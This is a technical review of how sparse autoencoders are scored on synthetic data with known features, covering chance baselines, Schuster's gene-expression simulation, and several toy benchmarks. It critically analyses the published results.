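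The choice of n matters a lot when the numbers of latents and features differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training autoencoders with 4,096 latents on their benchmark's 16,384 features, since they expect real models to have more features than any autoencoder has latents. An autoencoder that recovered 4,096 of the features perfectly would get an MCC of 1, and the other 12,288 would not affect the score. When there are more latents than features, the surplus latents don't affect the score either, whether they are copies, mixtures or dead.

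Chanin and Garriga-Alonso use a uniqueness score to check whether multiple latents match the same feature. They match each latent to its closest feature, count the distinct features matched, and divide by the number of latents. The score includes every latent, even those that aren't close to any feature. When there are more latents than features, the score can't reach 1, even if the autoencoder recovers every feature.

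### When two latents copy one feature

These measures can give very different results for the same autoencoder. In a small example, a three-dimensional embedding contains three independent on-off features whose directions are at right angles. The first two features have equal variance, and the third has a tenth as much. Two of the autoencoder's three latents point along the first feature's direction, and each supplies half that feature's strength. The third latent represents the second feature, and no latent represents the third feature. Each latent fires exactly when the feature it represents is present.

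| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.95 |
| R² from the embedding, for each feature | 1, 1, 1 |
| Highest correlation with a latent, for each feature | 1, 1, 0 |
| Highest cosine with a decoder column, for each feature | 1, 1, 0 |
| MCC | 0.67 |
| Uniqueness | 0.67 |
| Precision, recall and F1, averaged over latents | 1, 1, 1 |
| Latents correlating at 0.95 or more, for each feature | 2, 1, 0 |

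F1 is perfect because it is an average over latents, and every latent perfectly detects a feature. The missing feature has no latent, so the average doesn't include it. Explained variance barely falls because the missing feature contributes so little variance. MCC drops to 0.67 because the spare copy has to be paired with the missing feature, and their cosine is zero.

An MCC of 0.67 could also come from three latents that each point about 48 degrees away from their own feature. That autoencoder would have recovered none of the features well, while the one in the table recovered two exactly. The scores for individual features show this difference.

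Joshi and colleagues found a similar gap in DCI-D, which trains a predictor for each variable and checks whether each entry of the code helps predict only one of them. A code that had lost nine of ten variables received a perfect score.

A missing variable is not always a loss, because other variables may determine it. Joshi and colleagues give the example of a circuit described by temperature, resistance, current and voltage. Temperature determines the resistance, and voltage is current times resistance, so temperature and current determine the other two. None of the measures they examined can generally distinguish omitting a redundant variable from losing an independent one. A latent that tracks voltage is also not wrong just because the simulation computed voltage from the other quantities.

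### What random latents would score

With enough latents, some will resemble a feature by chance. The estimates of chance in this part are simple calculations, not published results, unless a source is named.

In a space with many dimensions n, the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one roughly follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1/√n. The largest of L draws from a standard bell curve is about √(2 ln L). The best of L random directions therefore has a cosine of about

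√(2 ln L / n)

For 3,200 latents in 100 dimensions, the approximation gives 0.40, which is slightly too high. The exact median is about 0.34, or 0.36 if opposite directions count as matches. A highest cosine of 0.4 would therefore be weak evidence of recovery, while 0.9 would be far above chance.

In very few dimensions, even a strict cosine threshold does little to rule out chance matches. About 0.7% of random directions in four dimensions have a cosine above 0.95 with any given direction, so we would expect about 27 chance matches per variable among 4,000 random latents, and about 0.1 among 20. Schuster's smaller simulation has a four-dimensional embedding and between 8 and 4,000 latents. If 27 latents matched one variable there, they could be mistaken for redundancy learned from the data, even though chance alone could produce that many.

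Schuster's threshold applies to correlations, and the calculation carries over to them only if the variable lies exactly along one direction and the embedding is whitened, meaning that it has the same variance in every direction. The calculation also leaves out the ReLU, which clips negative activations to zero. Clipping would usually lower a matching latent's correlation, so the real number of accidental matches is probably smaller.

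Small dimensions also raise the MCC expected by chance. In one experiment, Song and colleagues place 16 random features in eight dimensions and train autoencoders with 16 latents. The best match for a feature among 16 random directions typically has an absolute cosine of 0.68 with it. One-to-one pairing lowers that somewhat, because the best match may already be paired with another feature. Their L1 autoencoder's MCC of 0.63 is therefore probably not far above chance, but their TopK autoencoder's 0.97 is clearly far above it.

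Uniqueness has an even higher chance level. If each of 4,096 random latents is matched to the closest of 16,384 features, and every feature is equally likely to be closest, the matches will include about 3,620 different features, which gives a uniqueness of 0.88 without any training. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso report a hardly better score of 0.90 for the L1 design at an L0 of 25.

For correlations between activations and values, the number of inputs also matters. Joshi and colleagues show that a random code's MCC scales with the same expression, √(2 ln L / n), where n is now the number of inputs instead of the dimension. With 10,000 latents, it gives 0.14 for 1,000 inputs and 0.014 for 100,000. More data therefore reduces these accidental matches, but it doesn't reduce accidental matches between directions, because the dimension of the embedding stays the same.

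### Testing recovered latents by intervention

A latent can match a feature's direction without ever responding to the feature. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, tested for this by changing the activations of matched latents and observing the effect on the output of a toy network of the kind Elhage and colleagues introduced. The network compressed 32 features, each absent 95% of the time, into eight dimensions. During training it dropped the ten least important features, which left 22 to look for.

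Bal trained two TopK autoencoders, each with 128 latents, on the network's embeddings. The good one used k = 4, and the deliberately poor one used k = 13, far more than the one or two features present in a typical input. Bal matched each feature to the latent with the highest absolute cosine similarity. In the ablation test, Bal presented inputs containing only one feature, set its matched latent to zero, and compared the drop in that feature's output with the average change in the other outputs. In the steering test, Bal used inputs without the feature and forced its matched latent on.

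In the poor autoencoder, ablating the matched latent had no effect for 17 of the 22 features because the latent was not active on any of the 500 test inputs. In the good autoencoder, this happened for 2 of the 22.

The details of the experiment don't support the abstract's description of the 77% as a share of features that had passed the recovery threshold, a cosine of 0.90. The 77% counts 17 of the 22 features, using the nearest match for each, however poor. Bal identifies only one of these matches as above the threshold, at 0.92. Over three training runs, autoencoders with k = 13 recovered an average of 11% of the features, or two or three of the 22.

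Bal then retrained both autoencoders with a fully reproducible procedure. In the poor autoencoder, 18 of the 22 features passed the threshold, and 3 of those 18 (17%) had inactive latents. In the good autoencoder, 2 of 22 (9%) again had inactive latents. Bal attributes the changed counts to the retrained autoencoders' different weights. That is a weak explanation for a rise in recovery from 11% to 82%, because the three earlier runs had a standard deviation of only 6 percentage points. The better-supported estimate is therefore that 9% to 17% of the recovered features failed the ablation test.

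These failures occur because this network, like Elhage and colleagues' networks, stores some features in opposite pairs, such as two with a cosine of −0.9998. The autoencoder learned one latent for their shared axis. Because of the ReLU, the latent fires for only one of the two features, but it counts as a match for both under absolute cosine. All five inactive matches in the retrained autoencoders came from such pairs. Steering still worked for them because the direction was correct. Forcing the latent to a negative value, which the encoder can't produce, strongly raised the output of the missed feature.

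A researcher could catch these cases without intervention by keeping the sign of the cosine or by checking recall separately for each feature. Interventions add information about the latents that do fire. Among those, latents with a higher cosine tended to have more specific ablation effects, with a correlation of 0.86 in the good autoencoder and 0.47 in the poor one.

The study is small. It used one retrained autoencoder of each type, and Bal tested features only one at a time. Bal also tried the method on GPT-2 small, using directions estimated from example sentences for 83 concepts. Only seven concepts passed a much lower threshold of 0.5, too few to estimate a failure rate, and one of the seven had an inactive latent.

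## What is recovered when the variables first pass through a trained model?

In a real model, a sparse autoencoder can recover a variable only if the trained network preserves it. In Schuster's large simulation of gene expression, that network is an ordinary autoencoder, which is trained to compress its input and rebuild it. It turns simulated gene counts into dense embeddings. A sparse autoencoder is then trained to decompose the embeddings, so a variable can be lost at either stage.

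*Can sparse autoencoders make sense of latent representations?* (Schuster, 2024) used only three hidden variables and five observed ones in its October version before moving on to bone marrow cells. It concluded that sparse autoencoders can recover such hidden variables to some extent. Later revisions added the large simulation, and Schuster presented the finished paper at the Machine Learning in Computational Biology meeting in September 2025.

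### How the simulation makes a cell

The 100 hidden regulators in this simulation stand for what Schuster calls core programmes. A programme in a real cell might be a group of genes that become active together when the cell divides. The simulation turns programme levels into gene counts in four steps.

1. It draws a level for each programme from a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of random events and has a variance equal to its mean. Programme j has a mean of 1.1j, so the means run from 1.1 to 110. These levels are X.
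2. It shifts the levels according to the cell's batch, B. There are three batches, which imitate the technical differences between samples that a laboratory processes separately. The shifted levels are X′.
3. It sets some levels to zero according to the cell's type, A. A fixed table lists which programmes are on in each of 40 cell types, and each entry in the table had a 0.3 probability of being "on". The levels after this switch are X″.
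4. It adds the levels up into counts for 20,000 genes, Y. A matrix M of zeros and ones records which programmes feed which genes, and each entry had a 0.1 probability of being 1.

Suppose a gene is connected to only three programmes, with mean levels of 22, 55 and 88, and a cell's type allows only the second. If that programme has a level of 60 in this cell, the gene's count is 60. The levels drawn for the other two programmes don't affect it. An average gene in the simulation has about ten connections, about three of them to programmes that are on. Each programme is connected to about 2,000 genes.

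Schuster simulated 90,000 cells for training and 10,000 for validation. The simulated cells formed clusters by type and batch that looked similar to those in real bone marrow data, but their counts were generally higher and contained fewer zeros.

Two details of the generator affect the results. The simulation draws the on-off table once, not for each cell, so all cells of one type have the same programmes switched on. The gene counts depend only on X″ and give 20,000 sums of just 100 unknown levels, so anyone who knew M could calculate X″ from the counts, but not X.

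### What the ordinary autoencoder keeps

Schuster trained autoencoders with two, four or six layers, narrow or wide hidden layers, and embeddings of 20, 100, 150 or 1,000 dimensions. A linear regression then predicted each variable from the embedding, scored by R².

The autoencoders with a low enough validation loss reproduced the gene counts perfectly, but the regressions recovered the hidden variables only partly. They recovered X″ best, followed by the cell type A, the batch B, the shifted levels X′ and the original levels X.

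The batch is one step further from the counts than X′, yet the regressions recovered it better, so the number of steps between a variable and the counts does not fully explain this order. Schuster suggests that the kind of variable and its role in the simulation also matter. The design of the generator probably explains the difference. There are only three batches and 40 cell types, and each affects many genes, so an embedding that reproduces the counts almost has to contain them. X′ has a separate value for every programme in every cell, and the switch erases about 70% of those values.

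X′ should still be easier to predict than X. Cells in one batch share the same shifts, so the programmes that are on reveal the batch. For the programmes that are off, the batch still determines part of X′ but gives no information about X.

Deeper and wider autoencoders had lower validation losses, but Schuster found that they seemed to recover the distant variables less well. Training does not reward an autoencoder for preserving more of X than it needs to reconstruct the counts. The regressions could also explain part of the decline. For this simulation, Schuster fitted them by gradient descent for 100 passes through the data instead of solving them exactly, so a low R² may sometimes mean that the regression had not converged.

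### What the sparse autoencoder adds

The sparse autoencoders for the large simulation used an L1 penalty, with settings chosen after a sweep on the small one. Schuster compared them with PCA, ICA and singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA that does not require subtracting the mean first. The comparison used an autoencoder with a 150-dimensional embedding. Each score is the highest correlation between any of a method's outputs and a given variable. The sparse autoencoder's scores are averages over four dictionaries, with expansion factors of 20, 100, 200 and 500.

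| Variable | Sparse autoencoder | PCA | ICA | SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X″, levels after the switch | 0.74 ± 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| X′, levels after the batch shift | 0.43 ± 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| X, original levels | 0.19 ± 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.32 |
| A, cell type | −0.54 ± 0.01 | −0.12 | 0.02 | −0.09 |
| B, batch | 0.65 ± 0.01 | 0.56 | −0.01 | 0.62 |

For X″, the variable the embedding represents best, the sparse autoencoder beats PCA by 0.02, which is no more than its own standard error. It also had far more chances to find a match, because the four dictionaries have between 3,000 and 75,000 latents, while PCA can return at most 150 components here. For the original levels X, all three older methods score higher than the sparse autoencoder.

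Schuster accepts that the sparse autoencoders did not identify the variables significantly better than the baselines, but argues that they are useful for two things this comparison does not cover: discovering features nobody knew to look for, and conveniently changing a model's behaviour by adjusting a latent.

The paper's text is more positive than its table. It describes X″ and the gene counts as "nearly perfectly recovered", especially with larger hidden dimensions, but a correlation of 0.74 means the latent accounts for about 55% of a variable's variance. The table covers only one embedding size, so scores may have been higher at other sizes. At this size, though, a wider dictionary can't have helped much. A standard error of 0.02 over four dictionaries implies their scores typically differed from the average by only about 0.04, even though the largest had 25 times as many latents as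 the smallest.

The negative scores are harder to interpret. If −0.54 were the highest correlation among thousands of latents, every latent would correlate with the cell type at −0.54 or lower. Schuster may instead have picked the strongest correlation regardless of sign, kept the sign, and averaged over several values, in which case positive and negative values would partly cancel. That would also explain ICA's score of −0.01 for the batch. The caption also does not say how the 100 programmes were combined into a single number, although an average seems likely. The rows for A and B are therefore poor evidence for or against any method.

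### Why the original levels are lost

A short calculation, not in Schuster's paper, shows how much of X any method could have recovered. It ignores the batch shift and assumes that every programme is on in exactly 30% of cells.

Take a programme with mean μ, and let S be 1 when the programme is on and 0 when it is off, so that X″ = SX. If the programme is on, the counts can reveal X exactly. If it is off, they contain no information about X, and the best guess is its mean. The best predictor is therefore X in 30% of cells and the constant μ in the rest. Its variance is 0.3μ, compared with μ for X itself, and its correlation with X is

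√0.3 ≈ 0.55

This is the ceiling for every method in the table, however good the embedding.

A latent that tracks X″ perfectly stays far below the ceiling. The covariance of X″ and X is 0.3μ, and the variance of X″ is 0.3μ + 0.21μ², which gives a correlation of

0.3 / √(0.3 + 0.21μ)

For a programme with a mean of 55, this is about 0.09, because nearly all the variation in X″ comes from the programme switching on and off, which has nothing to do with X. When the programme is on, its level usually stays within about 7 of 55, but when it turns off, the level falls to zero.

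| Mean of the programme | Correlation of X″ with X | Correlation of X″ with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.41 | 0.66 |
| 11 | 0.19 | 0.94 |
| 55 | 0.09 | 0.99 |
| 110 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

Latents that matched X″ perfectly would have an average correlation with X of only about 0.11 across all 100 programmes, so the sparse autoencoder's low score for X is not evidence that it failed to learn X″.

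The last column also shows that the scores for X″ are easier to achieve than they look. A latent that detects whether a programme is on, but not its level, would pass Schuster's correlation threshold of 0.95 for 88 of the 100 programmes. A correlation of 0.74 is well below what even this latent would achieve for most programmes.

X″ and the switch are nearly identical, which also casts doubt on the table's row for cell type. For a programme with a mean of 55, any latent that correlates with X″ at 0.74 must correlate with the switch at 0.62 or more, unless the batch shifts are large enough to invalidate the calculation. The best score of −0.54 is inconsistent with this. Schuster may have scored a numerical label for the cell type instead of the 100 switches, in which case the result would depend on the arbitrary order in which the simulation numbered the types.

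The switch does not explain everything missing from the sparse autoencoder's latents. ICA scored 0.50 for X, close to the ceiling of 0.55. If that score is an average over programmes, the embedding still contained most of the recoverable information about X, in a form that a linear method could isolate. One revision of Schuster's paper concludes that variables with only an indirect effect and little structure can "practically not be recovered", which is too strong a conclusion for ICA.

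The methods probably differ in which variation they pick up. To predict X, a latent has to capture how far a programme is above or below its usual level in the cells where it is on. These deviations make up only 2.5% of the variance of X″ for a programme with a mean of 55. Leaving them out barely raises the reconstruction error, and an L1 penalty further favours leaving them out. ICA usually rescales the data first so that every direction has the same variance, so the deviations' small variance is no longer a disadvantage. The deviations are also zero whenever the programme is off, so they are not normally distributed, which helps ICA separate them.

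A ReLU latent could have captured some of this. If it stayed at zero up to the programme's mean of 55 and rose with the level above that, it would correlate with X at about 0.41 and with X″ at about 0.61. The sparse autoencoder scored 0.19, so few if any programmes had such a latent. If the embedding varies equally in all directions and contains as much of X as the ceiling allows, the earlier approximation for random directions implies that 3,000 to 75,000 random latents might reach 0.18 to 0.21 for X. The score of 0.19 may therefore be no better than chance.

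### Why the data are a hard case for sparsity

An average cell in this simulation has about 30 of 100 programmes switched on, which is far from sparse. With one latent per programme, a complete and correct description of such a cell would have an L0 of about 30, which a sparsity penalty discourages.

The embedding in the table also has more dimensions (150) than there are programmes (100), so each programme could have a direction at right angles to all the others. The autoencoder may still have used overlapping directions, but it didn't need to. The main advantage of sparse autoencoders over PCA and ICA is that they can handle superposition, and that is of little use here. The 20-dimensional embeddings would test this ability better, but the comparison with PCA and ICA does not include them.

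The fixed table of cell types creates a further problem, because the sparse autoencoder could learn one latent per cell type instead of one per programme. Each cell would then need one active latent instead of about 30. Cells of the same type differ only by small variations in their active programmes, so 40 such latents would reproduce about 98% of the total variance of X″, again ignoring the batch shift.

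The L1 penalty is much lower for this solution. If the programmes' directions are at right angles and every decoder column has length 1, the activations for an average cell add up to about 1,670 with one latent per programme, while a single latent for the cell type needs an activation of only about 350. One latent had a lower penalty than two in the comma example for the same reason, but here 30 features are merged instead of two. A dictionary with one latent per cell type would describe the cells well but contain no latent for any programme.

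The actual dictionaries did not go that far. A typical programme is on in 12 cell types, and a latent for only one of them would correlate with X″ at only about 0.24. A latent that fires at constant strength for eight of the 12, and for no other type, would reach 0.75, slightly more than the reported 0.74. Schuster's best latents could therefore be detectors for groups of cell types that share a programme, or they could be noisy copies of the programme itself. The correlations alone can't distinguish the two.

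Latents can also follow individual genes. Schuster warns that these latents are common and may make generative variables hard to identify in real data. The embedding was trained to reproduce 20,000 genes, and each gene's count is a mixture of programmes. If ten programmes with equal variance feed a gene, a latent that perfectly copies the gene's count has a correlation of only about 0.32 with each programme.

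### Can the latents reveal which genes belong together?

Because the programmes themselves were hard to find, Schuster also tested whether the latents could recover the connections in M. Biologists often want to know which genes act together, and a latent could help with that even if it doesn't match a programme's exact level.

The test used one of the better sparse autoencoders, trained on a 150-dimensional embedding with an expansion factor of 100. Of its 15,000 latents, 11,849 were active. Schuster computed the cosine similarity between every active latent and every gene, and treated a pair as linked if its similarity was above a threshold. Schuster then matched each latent to the programme with which it shared the most genes and, for each programme, reported the largest share of its genes linked to any one matched latent. This share averaged 75% to 95%, depending on the threshold, across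 the programmes that had a matching latent, which were more than half of the 100.

The similarity threshold strongly affects how much of a programme would be covered by chance. At the 20th percentile of all similarities, 80% of latent–gene pairs count as linked, so an average latent is linked to 16,000 of the 20,000 genes, and random links would cover about 80% of any programme. At the 70th percentile, 30% of pairs are linked, and random links would cover about 30%.

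As Schuster words it, the figure is 75% at the 20th percentile and 95% at the 70th. This is surprising, because raising the threshold can only remove links, so it can't increase how much of a programme a given latent covers. The average could still rise if poorly covered programmes lost their matches, but 75% at the lower threshold would be slightly worse than random links. The two figures seem more likely to be swapped, which would give the following comparison for a latent with an average number of links.

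| Threshold | Genes linked to the latent | Coverage by random links | Reported coverage, if reversed | Share of linked genes that belong to the programme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20th percentile | 16,000 | 80% | 95% | 12% |
| 70th percentile | 6,000 | 30% | 75% | 25% |

On this reading, the 75% is more informative than the 95%, although it is lower. It is two and a half times what random links would achieve, while the 95% is only slightly above its random level. Even at the stricter threshold, three-quarters of the genes on the latent's list would not belong to the programme, and a biologist using the list could not tell which ones.

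The last column is an estimate, since Schuster reports coverage but not precision. Coverage doesn't penalise extra links, so a latent linked to every gene would cover 100% of every programme while providing no information about any of them. A latent could also have high coverage with fewer links. The 30 or so programmes active in one cell type together feed about 96% of the genes, so a latent for that cell type could link to most of a programme's genes without isolating the programme.

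Choosing the best match makes this worse, because it favours the latents with the most links. Schuster ran binomial tests on the overlaps between latents and programmes, but the coverage figures come from the matches with the most shared genes. The paper describes no control with shuffled connections, which would assign each programme a random set of genes and then repeat the matching. If all latents had the same number of links, placed independently, such a control would give a best coverage of only about 34% at the 70th percentile, even with 11,849 latents to choose from. Real latents differ in how many genes they are linked to, so the control's coverage could approach the share of all genes linked to the most widely linked latent. If that share were three-quarters, the latent could reach 75% coverage even if it carried no information about M.

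## What is recovered when the features are linear directions by construction?

In Schuster's simulation, the trained model may lose a variable before the sparse autoencoder receives the embedding. Researchers can rule this out by building the embeddings themselves, without a trained model. They choose a direction for each feature, multiply it by a random strength, and add up the results. The linear representation hypothesis is then true by construction, and the decoder of a sparse autoencoder has exactly the right form to reproduce the data. The results still depend heavily on the researchers' choices of how many features there are, how many dimensions they share, and how often each feature is present.

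### The toy data of 2022

Sharkey, Braun and Millidge used this design in Conjecture's interim report. They drew 512 random directions in 256 dimensions. Each embedding contained an average of five features, with strengths between 0 and 1. Some features were more common than others, and some tended to occur together. A ReLU autoencoder with an L1 penalty and 512 latents recovered nearly all the directions. This slightly surprised them, because they had thought the autoencoder might reconstruct the embeddings well while learning the wrong directions.

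The measure of recovery was the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), which takes each feature's highest cosine with any latent and averages over the features. Recovery was good for L1 weights from about 0.03 to 0.3 and for dictionaries with one to eight times as many latents as features, although larger dictionaries needed a larger penalty. Because the original code was proprietary, another group repeated the toy experiments and published its own code in *Replication: Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*. Trenton Bricken at Anthropic and Adam Shai also replicated the experiments.

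It was less clear what happens when a dictionary has too few latents. Sharkey and colleagues thought it would learn either blends of features or only the most common ones. A 2023 explainer, *Explaining "Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders"*, points out that dictionaries half the correct size agreed especially well with larger ones. Its author conjectured that this is because small dictionaries learn true features in descending order of frequency. Later experiments also found that autoencoders strongly favour common features.

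### When the width and L0 are exactly right

The 2022 data had only two features per dimension. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, consider this too easy a test, because autoencoders for real models often have 32 to 256 latents per dimension. They placed 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 features present in each embedding and typical strengths around 1. They gave each autoencoder 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the average number present, neither of which anyone would know in practice.

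In the first version of the experiment, all features were equally common. TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Only 3 of the 3,200 features had a cosine above 0.8 with any BatchTopK latent.

The gap between TopK and BatchTopK is surprising, because the two rules differ only in whether the limit of 20 applies to each input or to the average over a batch. BatchTopK would seem to suit these data better, since the number of features present varies between embeddings and is exactly 20 in only about 9% of them. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions. This is plausible, but they report no experiment that isolates the effect.

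In the second version, the frequencies were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from about one embedding in 16 to one in 300,000. This imitates the long tail of rare latents that researchers see in autoencoders for real models. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three recovered 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common. Matryoshka found a few more medium-frequency features than the others but missed some of the most common ones.

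These percentages give equal weight to a feature that occurs once in 300,000 embeddings and one that occurs once in 16. We can use the published frequencies to estimate how much of the activity each design captured, assuming it recovered exactly the most common features.

| Share of features recovered | Rarest feature recovered | Share of all feature occurrences |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka) | one embedding in 35 | 55% |
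| 43% (TopK) | one embedding in 1,100 | 99% |

TopK would then have missed more than half of the features but only about 1% of their occurrences. That would be enough to describe typical embeddings, but not to find a rare feature that matters when it occurs. The other three designs would have missed nearly half of the occurrences as well.

### How wrong directions can reconstruct well

In 100 dimensions, a dictionary can explain 67% of the variance even if its directions are unrelated to the true ones, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the dictionary contains 3,200 random directions, and an encoder selects them one at a time, as in matching pursuit. The best of them typically has a cosine of about 0.34 with the embedding, so subtracting its contribution removes 0.34², or about 12%, of the squared error. If every later step did equally well, 20 steps would explain about 91% of the variance.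 Later steps probably do somewhat worse, but with an average cosine of 0.25, 20 steps would still explain 72%.

The autoencoders in this experiment compute all their activations at once, so they can't select directions as well, but training fits those directions to the data. Either way, a dictionary that contains none of the true features could easily reach 67%.

TopK's 99.9% covers only the directions in the decoder, and overlaps between features make it difficult for a latent to fire at the right times. Since random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, k features present at strength 1 add noise of about

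√(k/d)

to the projection onto any other feature's direction. For this experiment, the noise is √(20/100), or 0.45 of the strength of a feature that is really there. With nearly 3,200 absent features, about 40 would look at least as strong as a feature present at strength 1.

If an encoder projected the embedding onto all 3,200 correct directions and kept the 20 largest results, only about seven of the 20 would belong to features that are present, by the same approximation. Choosing different encoder directions would hardly help, because the features are spread evenly through the space and interfere in every direction. An autoencoder could therefore score almost perfectly on this test and still list mostly wrong features for a particular embedding.

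### A larger benchmark with related features

In Korznikov and colleagues' data, each feature occurs independently of the others. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built SynthSAEBench to include relationships between features. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, with an average of 34 present in each embedding. The benchmark generates each embedding in four steps.

1. It draws a random number for each feature and marks the feature as present if the number exceeds a threshold. The threshold determines how common the feature is, and correlations between the random numbers make some features tend to occur together.
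2. It draws a strength for each feature that is present, with an average between 4 and 5.
3. It applies a hierarchy to 10,880 of the features, which belong to 128 trees. A child feature can be present only if its parent is. No two children of the same parent can be present together, just as an animal can't be both a dog and a bird. The child's strength also rises and falls with the parent's.
4. It multiplies each direction by its feature's strength, adds up the results, and adds a constant vector.

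The frequencies follow a power law, as word frequencies do, with base rates from 40% down to 0.05%. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained each autoencoder on 200 million embeddings, with 4,096 latents for the 16,384 features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes another 35 autoencoders trained on this benchmark and assumes that they learn roughly the 4,096 most common features. This assumption fits the 2023 conjecture about small dictionaries.

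Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared five designs at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five training runs for each setting. Matryoshka had the best MCC and F1, with F1 peaking at about 0.88, but it reconstructed the embeddings poorly. Matching pursuit reconstructed them well but had poor MCC and F1. BatchTopK and JumpReLU fell in between and were almost equal at L0 values of 20 and 25.

Matryoshka's lead may depend on the hierarchy in the data, since its nested dictionaries favour general features such as the parents in the trees. The lead persisted when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the trees deeper, but they report no test without a hierarchy. Matryoshka had no such lead on Korznikov and colleagues' data, which has no hierarchy.

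Raising L0 increased recall but reduced precision. With more latents active per input, fewer features are missed, but more latents fire for features that are absent. No setting gave near-perfect values for both. At the lowest L0, Matryoshka also had dead latents, although many of these still fired on rare occasions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the problem by giving each nested dictionary its own auxiliary loss. Dead latents among the first 128 then learn from the error of those 128 alone, which is much larger than the error of the full dictionary.

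### How much better could the latents be?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained a logistic regression classifier, or probe, for each of the 4,096 most common features, using examples labelled with the correct answer, to find out how well a method could do with access to the true variables. The probes reached an average F1 of 0.974, with a precision of 0.980 and a recall of 0.968. A linear readout can therefore detect these features almost perfectly, so the autoencoders' errors are not due to missing information.

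The comparison is somewhat unfair to the autoencoders, even setting aside the labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tried 499 thresholds for each probe and kept the one with the best F1 on held-out training data, but they left the threshold for the latents at zero. Choosing a threshold for each latent might close part of the gap.

A later experiment suggests that better training can close most of the gap. *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* describes how Claude, Anthropic's language model, improved an autoencoder for this benchmark largely on its own. F1 rose from 0.88 to 0.97, about the same as the probes, and MCC rose from 0.78 to 0.84. One change was to start training with a higher L0 and gradually lower it to the target. Another prevented most of the nested dictionaries in a Matryoshka autoencoder from passing gradients to one another. A third replaced the usual encoder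 with one based on LISTA, a network that imitates the steps of a sparse coding algorithm.

The autoencoder trained without labels, but Claude needed the true features to see which changes improved the scores. Nobody could choose settings this way for a real model, whose true features are unknown. The post's author suspects that many of the gains come from over-optimising for this simulation, and plans to test the changes on variants with different properties.

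MCC has a lower ceiling than F1 here. In the discussion of the post, the author reports that a decoder with 4,096 columns reached an MCC of only about 0.87 even when it received the true activations. The reason is probably that the columns have to make up for features that have no latent. Suppose a parent feature always occurs with one of four equally common children, and none of the children has a latent. If all strengths are 1, the column that minimises the squared error for the parent's latent is

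w₀ + ¼(w₁ + w₂ + w₃ + w₄)

where w₀ is the parent's direction and the others are the children's. If the five directions are at right angles, this column has a cosine of only 0.89 with the parent. The latent fires at exactly the right times, but its direction contains a little of every child. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call this kind of mixing hedging. They regard it as a problem for new designs to solve.

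### Matching pursuit and superposition

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also varied the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the number of features the same. With fewer dimensions, the features overlap more. As the overlap increased, explained variance fell for four of the five designs. For matching pursuit, explained variance rose while MCC and F1 fell.

The earlier calculation for random dictionaries helps explain this. With 4,096 random directions and 25 steps, matching pursuit could explain roughly 20% of the variance in 1,536 dimensions, 35% in 768 and 70% in 256. In a smaller space, some latent is more likely to point towards what remains of the embedding, whether or not that latent matches a feature. Matching pursuit is the design best able to exploit this because it searches again after every step.

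Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that more expressive encoders can easily overfit in this way, and that this may be why simple linear encoders are so hard to beat. A LISTA-based encoder later succeeded, which suggests the problem is more specific to matching pursuit, although its autoencoder was tuned to the benchmark.

Stronger correlations between features also generally improved reconstruction, measured by explained variance, but slightly reduced recovery, measured by F1, as one would expect if some latents merge features that usually occur together. Making feature strengths more variable improved MCC but reduced F1 for every design. A feature's strongest occurrences make its direction easier to learn, while its weakest are hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. With highly variable strengths, the plain L1 design had the best MCC of any design, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso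 could not explain.

### Why the studies disagree

The three synthetic datasets differ in several ways. The last two rows of the table are estimates based on the assumption that all features are independent and equally strong. The estimate in the final row is also based on an encoder that projects the embedding onto every true direction and keeps as many features as are present.

| | Conjecture | Korznikov and colleagues | Chanin and Garriga-Alonso |
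|---|---|---|---|
| Features | 512 | 3,200 | 16,384 |
| Dimensions | 256 | 100 | 768 |
| Features present on average | 5 | 20 | 34 |
| Latents per feature | 1 in the main test | 1 | 0.25 |
| Noise from overlaps, relative to a feature | 0.14 | 0.45 | 0.21 |
| Present features correctly identified | 5 of 5 | 7 of 20 | 30 of 34 |

The noise is probably an important reason why BatchTopK and JumpReLU did so badly in Korznikov and colleagues' test. An autoencoder learns each direction from the inputs on which the corresponding latent fires. If most of those inputs don't contain the feature, the latent receives a poor signal. Noise can't be the whole explanation, though, because TopK learned nearly all the directions from the same data.

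The measures also differ: Korznikov and colleagues count recovered features as a share of all features, while Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average F1 over latents. On SynthSAEBench, 4,096 perfect latents would recover only 25% of the features by the first measure but have an F1 of 1. The scores of 0.88 on one benchmark and 8% on the other therefore contradict each other less than they seem to.

How often features occur also matters. Even the rarest features in SynthSAEBench should occur around 100,000 times in 200 million embeddings, and a dictionary with 4,096 latents can omit most of the rare features without affecting its F1 score. In Korznikov and colleagues' second test, rare features count fully toward the score, and the rarest are less than a hundredth as common as the rarest in SynthSAEBench.

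These differences can't explain everything, because Korznikov and colleagues also tested their four designs on SynthSAEBench and ranked them differently from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso.

| Design | MMCS at L0 = 20 | MMCS at L0 = 100 | Explained variance at L0 = 20 | Explained variance at L0 = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| JumpReLU | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| BatchTopK | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
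| Matryoshka | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.77 | 0.84 |

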